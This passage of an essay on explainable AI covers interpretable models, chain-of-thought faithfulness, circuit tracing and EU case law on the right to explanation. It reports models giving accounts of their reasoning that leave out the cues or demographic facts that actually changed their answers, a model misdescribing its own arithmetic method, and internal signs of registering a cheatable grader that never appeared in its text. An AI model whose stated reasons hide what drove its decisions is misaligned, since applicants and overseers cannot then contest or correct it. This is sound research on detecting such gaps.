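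This theory fits the positive results better than a theory about the form of the explanation, because the successes include written explanations, feature scores and concept scores. In the maze studies, lay participants had a short task with a definite answer they could check themselves. In the study of dog-breed classifiers, warned participants rejected the faulty model only when they had the concept explanation, which can score a suspected fault separately. Heat maps can highlight a visible fault on images that contain it, but they did not lead participants to reject the model, even after a warning. The benefit in the strep throat study may have a different cause, since people who simply trusted the AI more would also have done better.

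The theory also suggests which explanations could help with a loan. A loan officer can't verify a prediction that an applicant will default, because the outcome isn't known yet. Applicants can easily verify parts of the lender's reasoning, though. If the explanation states the income on file, they can compare it with their payslips. But they would need evidence about other borrowers to check whether that income justifies a refusal.

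### Why success is hard to measure

Most research on explanations does not test them on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers by searching for keywords related to explainability, and only 128 of them reported a human study. The count is rough because it depends on keywords, but even several times as many human studies would be a small share. Quality is also a problem, as the medical imaging review rated only eight of its studies (15.7 percent) as having a low risk of bias.

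Many studies with participants use a proxy task, such as guessing the model's output, because it is easier to set up than a real decision. This can mislead, as in the apartment experiments, where the people who were best at guessing the output were no better at pricing apartments. Questionnaires about trust are another convenient substitute. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a review of 229 studies, found that researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it, with few standard scales, and often measure reliance by what people do.

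Decision accuracy is a more relevant outcome, but to measure it, researchers need to know which decisions were right. In lending, they can observe whether approved borrowers repay, but not whether refused applicants would have. Accuracy also leaves out other purposes of an explanation. A letter that helps an applicant correct a wrong entry may be valuable even if it doesn't make the loan officer's decisions more accurate on average.

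People may also react to the mere presence of an explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a control for this, in which researchers shuffled the reasons for the AI's recommended insulin doses and gave them to doctors without telling them the reasons had been shuffled. If doctors benefit as much from shuffled reasons as from real ones, the benefit can't come from the content of the explanation.

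Choosing participants is also difficult. Online workers are cheap to recruit, but they lack a doctor's or loan officer's training and lose little if they are wrong. Recruiting professionals solves only part of this problem, because the right to explanation belongs to the person the decision affects. Participants in these experiments made decisions with AI advice, predicted models' outputs, rated models, or judged explanations. None had to use an explanation to challenge a refusal of their own loan or benefit claim.

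## Does using a simpler model solve the problem?

Many of the failures described so far arise because a separate method has to explain a model that nobody can read. An organization could avoid this by using an inherently interpretable model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organizations should use such models for decisions that can seriously affect someone's life, as in criminal justice and healthcare.

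The argument for using a simpler model starts with the risk that an explanation of a black box is unfaithful to it. If a readable copy of the black box agrees with it in 90 percent of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the recipient can't tell which. Even a copy with nearly identical outputs may rely on different facts. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS's scores, found that race contributed to the formula, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, so race could contribute to the formula even if COMPAS doesn't use it.

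This objection applies to explanations that imitate the whole model. A sufficient reason or a counterfactual can be exact without imitating the model, although both are hard to compute or check for large neural networks. Rudin's case for replacing black boxes therefore also depends on the claim that simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones when the data are meaningful facts in a table.

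### How three readable models reach a decision

A rule list is a series of if-then rules, of which the first that applies determines the outcome. Rudin presents one that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. CORELS searches for the list that minimizes

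share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

A scorecard assigns whole-number points to a few facts and adds them up. Suppose a lender uses the one below and approves applicants with at least 2 points.

| Fact | Points | One applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 1 | 1 |
| At least £500 a month left after bills | +2 | +2 |
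| At least two years in current job | +1 | 0 |
| Debts above half of yearly income | −2 | −2 |
| Missed a payment in the past year | −3 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 |

A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−total)), converts the total into an estimated chance of repayment. This applicant's total of 1 point gives a 73 percent chance, and the lender refuses the loan. Two years in the job would raise the total to 2 points (88 percent), and lower debts would raise it to 3 (95 percent). The applicant can also see that high debts and a short time in the job together guarantee a refusal, because the total then cannexceed 1, whatever the other facts are. The table therefore provides the score, the counterfactuals and the sufficient reason.

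A generalized additive model replaces the fixed points with curves. Income's contribution might rise from −1 at £15,000 to +1 at £40,000 and then level off. The lender explains a decision by reading one value from each curve and adding them. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used version, learns its curves from many small trees and can add terms for pairs of facts.

### How much accuracy is lost?

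Rudin reports that the three rules and COMPAS have similar error rates in Broward County, both for people who were arrested again and for people who were not, although COMPAS uses more than 130 facts. But experts designed COMPAS rather than using machine learning to produce it, and its documentation suggests that people could understand it if its owner published it. The comparison shows that a secret tool isn't necessarily more accurate than three rules, but it doesn't show that three rules match the best model a computer could learn. Rudin also cites studies in which standard and interpretable learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

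*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) provides a stronger test for credit. It compared 16 kinds of model, 14 of them tuned, on 51 datasets. The figures below are the probability that a model ranks a random borrower who defaulted as riskier than a random borrower who did not. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Data | Logistic regression | Additive model (EBM) | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
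| Credit card defaults in Taiwan | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| German credit | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 |

On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the additive model ranks 2 fewer pairs correctly per thousand than the best model, and logistic regression ranks 26 fewer. On the German credit dataset, each model's result varies by about 0.02 depending on how the researchers split the data, and the models differ from each other by less than that. These results support additive models more than they support short scorecards or rule lists, which the benchmark did not include.

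Simpler models do less well on other data. *Compositional Function Networks* (2025) warns that additive models may predict poorly when inputs interact in complex ways. In the *TabArena* test on noise from aircraft wing sections, the EBM's typical error was 1.8 times the best model's, and linear regression's was 4.4 times. In *XNNTab* (2025), on a scale from 0 to 1, logistic regression scored within 0.04 of boosted trees on three of seven datasets but more than 0.4 lower on three others.

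The more complex models that simpler ones compete with have also improved. Tabular foundation models train in advance on many tables, often artificial ones, and then make predictions from a lender's past cases without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the *TabArena* rankings as of October 31, 2026. The ratings work like chess ratings, so a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. The last column shows how much lower the best model's error is, averaged over the datasets.

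| Model | Rating | Average gap to the best |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 988 | 33.8% |

At these ratings, Kumo-Tabular should beat the EBM on about 98 datasets in 100, and LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71. The margin of a win may be tiny, but a 20.6 percent gap is not small. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) stated that most algorithms perform similarly on tabular data, which is no longer true in general. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) claimed more cautiously that there is no strict trade-off on such data.

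Credit still seems to be a favorable case for simpler models. In the 2025 results, the EBM's gap to the best model averaged 14.4 percent over all the datasets, but only about 1.5, 2 and 4 percent on the three credit datasets. The 2026 rankings are averages, so they don't show whether the newest models have pulled ahead on credit too.

A lender also can't know in advance which readable model will do best. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting numbers. No method was consistently best at predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as default.

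### Why a simple model might be good enough

Model multiplicity, the existence of many different models that are about equally accurate, is one reason to expect a simple model to do well. Suppose 1,000 of the rules a lender could use are short enough to read, and a rule's length has no bearing on its accuracy. If one in 100,000 rules is about as accurate as the best, there is a 1 percent chance that at least one of the short rules is. The chance rises to 63 percent if one in 1,000 rules is that accurate, and to nearly 100 percent if one in 100 is.

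Many rules tend to be equally good when the outcome is hard to predict. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on later events that aren't on the application form, such as illness or losing a job, so no rule can be very accurate and many come close to the best one. But the noise of a wing follows physical laws, so measurements narrow down the right formula much further. This may be why additive models do so much better on the credit data than on the wing data.

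The reasoning fails if only complex rules can be accurate. The lender that looks up 20 yes-or-no facts in a randomly filled table of decisions is an example. Changing any one of the table's 1,048,576 entries produces a rule that is wrong about only one possible applicant, so there are at least that many nearly perfect rules. Yet for almost every such table, no one-page rule does much better than guessing.

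More data can also help distinguish between rules that seem equally accurate. If a rule is right 80 percent of the time, a test on 1,000 cases measures its accuracy only to within about 2.5 percentage points, so a rule that is one point worse may look just as good. With a million cases, the margin is less than a tenth of a point.

Even when a good simple rule exists, it may reject applicants whom an equally accurate rule would approve. Those applicants can see from the rule why they were refused, but the rule doesn't explain why the lender chose it.

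### What a readable rule leaves open

Anyone who reads the CORELS list can see that it treats young men differently from young women with the same record, which makes the rule easier to challenge. The rule's accuracy doesn't justify its use of sex. *FlagGAM* (2026), which proposes a method for learning readable rules, warns that such rules may reflect bias, measurement errors or how the data was collected.

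A simple rule also gives the wrong result if the data are wrong, but it has fewer entries to get wrong. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, more than half of forms with 130 facts contain an error. The share is 73 percent, compared with 4 percent for the scorecard's four facts, which an applicant can check in a minute.

The scorecard describes how the lender decides, not what causes people to repay. It awards a point for two years in the same job, but people with secure incomes may be more likely both to stay in a job and to repay their debts. An applicant who stays in a bad job to earn the point will get the loan without becoming any more able to repay it.

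A model's readability also depends on its size. *No silver bullet* notes that nobody has rigorously defined an interpretable model. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) finds that when EBMs learn terms that combine two facts, those terms are too irregular for practitioners to interpret meaningfully or compare with what they know. Koike restricts each term to a simple bell-shaped surface and reports accuracy comparable to standard additive models on six datasets.

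Small models can mislead too. A decision tree for the three-fact lending rule might test employment first, then debt, then income. The path for the refused borrower would read "short employment, low debt, insufficient income", although insufficient income alone guarantees refusal. The borrower still needs a sufficient reason, which is easy to compute from a tree. In the apartment experiments described earlier, people who could see a model's formula were worse at correcting its largest error.

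### Cost and secrecy

Building a good readable model takes more work than building a black box. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* observes that companies have invested heavily in black boxes, partly because these models require little effort. Billa and colleagues found that methods that search for especially compact models take significantly longer to train. Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions, analyst and computer time costs less than a flawed model, and notes that CORELS found the best rule list for the Broward County data in under a minute. Being able to interpret a model can also help people improve it. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent on fixed data, while interpreting the results and correcting the data led to significant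 gains.

Trade secrecy is a harder objection to answer, because few customers would pay for each use of a three-line rule they could copy. Rudin sees public policy as the only solution, and suggests paying developers a lump sum for models they then publish. Rudin also considers banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least requiring companies to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The reporting requirement seems easier to enforce, since the regulator would not have to decide when two models are equally accurate.

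Companies also argue that secrecy stops people from gaming a model. Rudin answers that if a score measures something real, people who try to raise it will improve what it measures. That is true when people pay off debts to raise their score, but not necessarily when they stay in a job for the same reason.

### Text and images

Rule lists and scorecards need inputs that are meaningful on their own, and a single pixel or word means little by itself. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that interpretable algorithms can't handle many real problems, and cites the view that doctors must use whatever works best for patients on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin replies that researchers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. If they succeed, doctors don't have to choose between accuracy and interpretability, but researchers need to show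 this for each task.

The largest inherently interpretable language model described here is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes its training on about 1.35 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and a program that labels text with them. An extra layer just before the model's output represents these concepts. The score of each possible next token is exactly the sum of contributions from the concepts and from an unlabeled remainder.

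Steerling-8B's average benchmark results are within about 10 percent of those of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Because the amounts of computation differ, this comparison doesn't show how much interpretability itself reduces performance. To measure that, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computation. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale.

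Users can trace an output to concepts, parts of the input and related training texts. They can also weaken a concept and rerun the model to see what changes. But only the model's last step is a readable sum, like a scorecard with 33,000 lines that a large, opaque network fills in. Users can see that a concept such as "debt" favored a certain word, but not how the network decided that the concept was present. A list of the concepts behind each word also doesn't amount to a rule for granting loans.

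Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts that a decision tree can't replace a language model and proposes dividing the work instead. For a benefit claim, for example, a language model reads the documents and proposes values for facts such as employment, income and residency. A Bayesian network, a diagram with stated probabilities for how the facts depend on one another, then draws the conclusion. If the proposed values don't fit together, the system has the language model reread the documents.

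The proposal is a design without performance figures, and Leonelli calls the translation of text into facts its least certain part. If the language model misread a letter, the decision would still be wrong, but the claimant would see "unemployed since March" in the record and could correct it without understanding how the model read the letter.

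## Can the decisions of large language models be explained?

A large language model can screen job applications and explain each rejection in fluent prose, which no scorecard or decision tree can do. Setting up a model to do this takes little work. The prompt in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tells the model to act as a candidate screening agent, gives it a job description and a résumé, and asks for one or two sentences of reasoning followed by a "Yes" or "No" to an interview. An employer could copy those sentences into a rejection letter.

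The reasons a language model gives for a decision may not be the reasons for its output. The model produces text one token at a time and computes each token from all the text before it, so reasoning that comes before the answer can affect the answer. But when a model screens a job applicant, the résumé is also part of the input. The applicant's name or writing style can affect the answer directly, or affect which reasons the model gives. Nothing in this process ensures that the stated reasons include every fact that affected the answer.

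### Adding a cue

Researchers call the reasoning before an answer a chain of thought. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tests whether it is faithful in four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that favors a particular wrong answer, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changes to the one the cue favors.
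4. Check whether the new chain of thought acknowledges the cue.

The third step shows that the cue influenced the answer, and it doesn't require looking inside the model. The text is an incomplete account of the decision if it leaves out a cue that changed the answer, and even if it acknowledges the cue, it may leave out other influences that nobody planted.

Young credits Turpin and colleagues (2023) with introducing this kind of test. They found that cues such as an expert's supposed opinion systematically shifted models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the cues that had changed its answers only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. Chains that left out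 the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation isn't necessarily complete. Even so, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than other language models do.

Young tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026, on 498 questions. With the five cues in the table below, the answer changed to the one the cue suggested in 10,276 of 29,880 runs. The reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7 percent of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently have higher rates.

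| Cue | Acknowledged, by one AI judge | Acknowledged, by keywords and three AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

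The columns differ because the single judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the cue, while the other method accepted any text with a matching phrase. Reasoning that mentions the professor in passing can therefore pass the phrase-matching test but fail the judge's. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent here, compared with 39 percent in the test by Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. An employer couldn't quote one of these percentages as the reliability of its screening tool, because they depend so heavily on the test.

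Applicants might see only the final answer, not the chain of thought. A keyword search found the cue in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but an answer to a multiple-choice question may omit it simply because the answer is short. Either way, an employer that keeps only the final answer loses much of the evidence about what influenced that answer.

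Written reasoning can also be wrong when nobody plants a cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models gave plausible arguments for answering yes to both. Models in commercial use contradicted themselves this way at rates of up to 13 percent, compared with 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. This test detects only reasoning that leads to a contradiction, so it misses most of what a cue test would find.

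Newer models may do more of their computation outside the text, so their written reasoning would cover less of it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth, a technique that allows it to work outside the usual sequential reasoning.

### What the reasons leave out in loan and job decisions

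Job applications rarely have a known correct decision, but they contain many facts that might influence a model. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such facts influenced seven language models, using 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. Another language model read a few applications and proposed facts that might matter, such as religion or the formality of the writing. For each fact, it then produced two versions of an application that were supposed to differ only in that fact.

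A model's decision can change by chance, so the researchers compared how many applications gained from a fact with how many lost. If the fact has no effect, the two numbers should be about equal. They reported a fact as an unmentioned influence if the difference was statistically significant and the reasoning cited the fact in at most 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other, and its reasoning didn't mention religion in either case. Both explanations discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, which was an insurmountable concern in the rejection but less important than creditworthiness in the approval. Across all 2,500 applications, belonging to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, or about 90 approvals. The rejected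 applicant might well have been approved with less debt, so the stated reason could be true and even useful, but it would still hide the fact that the decision depended on the sentence about religion.

A standard discrimination audit could easily miss some of the other influences. Signs of good English raised loan approvals by 2.1 to 4.8 points in three models, and formal writing raised them by 3.3 to 4.4 points in two. Unmentioned effects of gender always favored women, and those of race or ethnicity always favored minorities. Grok 4.1 Fast had fewer unmentioned influences, partly because its reasoning mentioned demographic facts much more often, which makes their influence easier to challenge but does not remove it. One fact related to race came up in 67.5 percent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent of GPT-4.1's.

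The method finds only facts that a person or another model has proposed for testing. The altered applications may also differ in more than the intended fact, although a quality check removed 42 percent of the proposed facts for this reason. When Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply biases without mentioning them, their method detected 85 percent of them.

Test results can also go out of date. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave paired résumés to 14 models. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only one from 2023, favored White applicants by 2.12 percentage points. The models from 2024 or later either showed no significant gap or favored Black applicants by 0.37 to 3.01 points. An employer that has tested one model therefore can't assume that a newer one will behave the same way or be biased in the same direction.

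### Tracing a computation inside the model

Changing the facts in an application shows which ones affect the output, but not how. Some researchers therefore try to trace the model's computation. They look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that ideally correspond to recognizable concepts, and for circuits, which are parts of the network that together produce a particular behavior.

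In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate large parts of the model using features. Only about a hundred features are active for each token. They run the model on a prompt, record the active features, and add corrections so that the output matches the original exactly. They then draw a graph in which each link shows how much one feature contributed to another. For instance, a feature with an activity of 2 adds 0.6 to the input of the next feature if the link between them has a weight of 0.3.

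The graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt, so a program removes those with little influence on the output. People then label and group the remaining features. Finally, they strengthen or weaken some features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The team's companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), gives an example of a model describing its own method incorrectly. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. In the graph, one path estimated the rough size of the sum, while another determined from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit had to be 5. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, as schools teach. That method is valid, but it isn't the one the graph shows. A rejected applicant could likewise be given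 a sensible reason that played no part in the decision.

More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's own safety tests of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reported in a June 2026 system card and summarized by a company blog (Digital Applied, 2026). In coding exercises where the model could cheat the grader, about 24 percent of training episodes contained internal signs that the model was registering the grading, but these almost never appeared in its written text. The signs affected how the model presented its work but not the code itself.

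### How much does tracing capture?

When Ameisen and colleagues ran their largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model without corrections, it predicted the same next token as the original model in 50 percent of cases. They excluded easy cases, in which the original model was more than 80 percent confident.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports two finer measures. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that travels from the prompt through features alone, without passing through a correction. The completeness score is more lenient because it assesses each step separately. The best of four designs scored 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness, so about 38 percent of the influence still passed through at least one correction, a component that nobody had interpreted. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that removing such corrections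 from circuits severely disrupts the model.

The graphs also omit part of how attention moves information between tokens, because the method holds attention fixed. A graph can show that information from one line of a résumé reached the decision, but not why the model drew on that line and ignored another.

Reading a graph takes a lot of work. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and loses a fifth of the explained behavior, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links often remain. When Anthropic announced the method in March 2025, it said that understanding a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still relied on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph. A résumé and a job description together can exceed a thousand words, and a large employer may reject thousands of applicants.

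In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) argues that transcoders need too many features to run efficiently inside deployed models, and that explaining a decision afterwards is too late to prevent harm. Yang would rather build models with readable checkpoints where people can intervene. The objection about timing applies less to a job applicant, who asks for an explanation only after being rejected.

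Testing whether a person's demographic group affected a decision may not require a full trace of the model's computation. Arcuschin and colleagues cite the study by Karvonen and Marks as evidence that internal representations of demographic groups cause biases similar to those in their own study. An employer with access to a model's internals could look for such a representation, alter it and see whether the decision changes.

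### Can there be several correct circuits?

Better tools may capture more of the computation, but finding a small circuit can be hard in principle. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network that is also a component of language models. They call a set of neurons a sufficient circuit if it reproduces the network's output on its own. Many versions of the search for a small sufficient circuit are NP-hard, even for a single input. The search remains hard in shallow networks, and many versions are also hard to solve approximately.

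Adolfi and colleagues also show that a more modest search is fast. Suppose someone switches off a network's neurons one by one in a fixed order. The output is right at the start and wrong by the end, so at some point switching off a single neuron breaks it. A program can find such a point among a million neurons in about 20 tests by repeatedly halving the list. The neurons still on just before that point form a circuit that contains at least one essential neuron but may include many superfluous ones. Like the earlier results on neural networks, the hardness results concern only the worst case.

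A circuit that works on the tested inputs may fail on others. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) addresses this problem by using verifiers to find circuits that provably stay close to the network's output over a whole range of inputs. The experiments covered standard image networks, which are far smaller than current language models. A suitable range is also harder to define for a résumé than for an image.

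Even a circuit that perfectly explains a model's behavior may not be the only one that does. As *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports, Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that several circuits in the same network can implement the same behavior. They used networks that compute logical functions and are small enough for a computer to list every candidate circuit.

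A toy network described by Hadad and colleagues shows how this happens. Adapted to lending, it receives two yes-or-no facts, sufficient income and long employment, and has six parts:

- Part 1 outputs 1 if income is sufficient.
- Parts 2 and 3 each output 1 if employment is long.
- Parts 4 and 5 each output 1 if exactly one of the two facts holds.
- Part 6 always outputs 0.

The network approves an application if an odd number of parts output 1, which happens exactly when income is sufficient. Part 1 alone gives the same decisions. So do parts 2 and 4 together, although they use employment as well as income. Switching off parts doesn't show which of these circuits is the real one, because removing any one of parts 1, 2 and 4 changes some decisions.

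Someone who found the first circuit would conclude that the lender ignores employment, while someone who found the second would conclude that the lender uses it. But running the network on all four possible applications shows that employment never affects a decision. An applicant can therefore be told that a longer employment record would not have helped, regardless of which circuit is the better explanation.

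This supports one reply to the problem, that a circuit doesn't have to be unique if it correctly predicts the effects of changes. The reply is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether a program uses a forbidden fact at all. Sun and Toneva (2026) note in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation, and they propose to study when two models share an interpretation. Listing all the circuits that fit a decision by a large language model is infeasible, and experiments on tiny networks don't show how many there would be.

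### What can an employer truthfully tell an applicant?

Suppose a language model rejects an applicant, and its reasoning cites her lack of experience managing a team. The employer can truthfully say that the model produced this text. To find out whether the experience mattered, the employer can add two years of team management to the résumé and run the model again with the same prompt. Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so both versions need many runs. If the original résumé gets an interview in 4 of 100 runs and the altered one in 71, the employer can report those figures as a counterfactual explanation, which holds regardless of which circuit produced the output.

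Other facts may also have affected the decision. The employer can test them in the same way, including ones the reasoning never mentions, such as the applicant's name. Small effects take many runs to detect. If a different name would raise her chance of an interview from 50 to 53.7 percent, the employer would need about 2,900 runs of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level. The employer therefore can't rule out an effect of her ethnicity just because the reasoning doesn't mention it or a handful of reruns gave the same result. It can report which changes it tested and how large an effect the tests could have missed.

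A sufficient reason is harder to establish, because it has to hold whatever the rest of the résumé contains. Suppose the employer tests the model on 300 randomly chosen résumés from applicants without a driving license, and the model rejects them all. The employer can be 95 percent confident that the model would reject at least 99 percent of such applicants, but can't guarantee that the model would reject every one.

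These statements apply only to the model version and prompt that the employer tested. An employer that uses another company's model should run the tests before that company changes or withdraws it. If the employer needs exact reasons, it can use the language model only to extract facts from the résumé and a readable rule to make the decision, much as Leonelli proposes for benefit claims.

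## What explanation does the law require?

An employer or lender that knows why its model rejected someone must also know how much the law requires it to tell them. In the European Union, this depends mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied to organizations that handle personal data since May 2018.

### The GDPR and the dispute about its wording

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organization may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organization that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view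 and contest the decision.

Articles 13 and 14 require organizations to tell people about these automated decisions without waiting for a request, whether they collect the data from the person or get it from someone else. Article 15 lets people request this information themselves. All three articles cover "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing.

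None of these articles mentions an explanation, but recital 71 does. A recital is an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a regulation but creates no duty by itself. Recital 71 repeats the safeguards in Article 22 and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached".

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi concluded that the GDPR creates only a right to be informed. They distinguished an account of how a system works in general from an account of one decision. Articles 13 and 14 usually apply before any decision exists, so they can only require the general account, and Article 15 uses the same words. The drafting history supported this reading, because the European Parliament had wanted a right to explanation in the binding text, but the final version mentions it only in a recital. Wachter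 and her colleagues accepted that courts might still derive a right to explanation from Article 22.

Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information is meaningful only if the person who receives it can use it, for instance to contest a decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of account are so different, because anyone who knows exactly how a system works can apply that knowledge to their own case. A borrower who knows the lender's rule in the three-fact example can work out why they were refused. But this argument holds only if the account is precise. "We consider your income, debts and employment" also describes how the system works but doesn't tell the borrower why the lender refused.

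Opinion gradually moved towards Selbst and Powles. Shortly before the EU adopted its AI Act, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, wrote that the debate seemed to have shifted in favor of reading a right to explanation into the GDPR. It cited Advocate General Pikamäe, an adviser to the EU's highest court, who thought people should learn both how an organization calculates a score and "the reasons for a certain result".

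### When a score counts as a decision

Pikamäe was advising the Court of Justice of the European Union on *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that predicts whether people will pay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the facts it had used and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to intervene, and OQ went to court.

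The German court asked whether calculating a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22. The Court of Justice answered that it can if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court, banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

If the Court had treated only the bank's action as a decision, it would have left a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not have had to explain its logic, and the bank could not have explained it because banks generally don't have that information. *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) notes that this ruling was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22.

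MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to decide OQ's own case by determining whether the score had played a decisive role in the refusal and whether an exception to Article 22 made the scoring lawful. The right is also limited because it depends on how strongly the lender relies on the score. If a bank's staff treat the score as one factor among several and often depart from it, Article 22 may apply to neither company, and applicants may lose their claim to information about the logic.

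### The procedure and principles actually applied

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union said what an explanation must contain. A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. When CK asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

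An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done its duty. CK sued again. This time the court appointed an expert, who listed what she needed:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as date of birth and address
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the agency had assigned to her for each factor
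- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to disclose the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after it scored CK. This would have let CK compare her treatment with other people's, which the guest in the nightclub example could not do.

The Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result in their case. This settled the main point in favor of Selbst and Powles. The Court relied on recital 71 and on the purpose of the information, since people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. It also compared translations of "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions stress that the information must be useful, the Romanian that it must be relevant, and the Spanish and Polish that it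 must be important. The Court treated these meanings as complementary.

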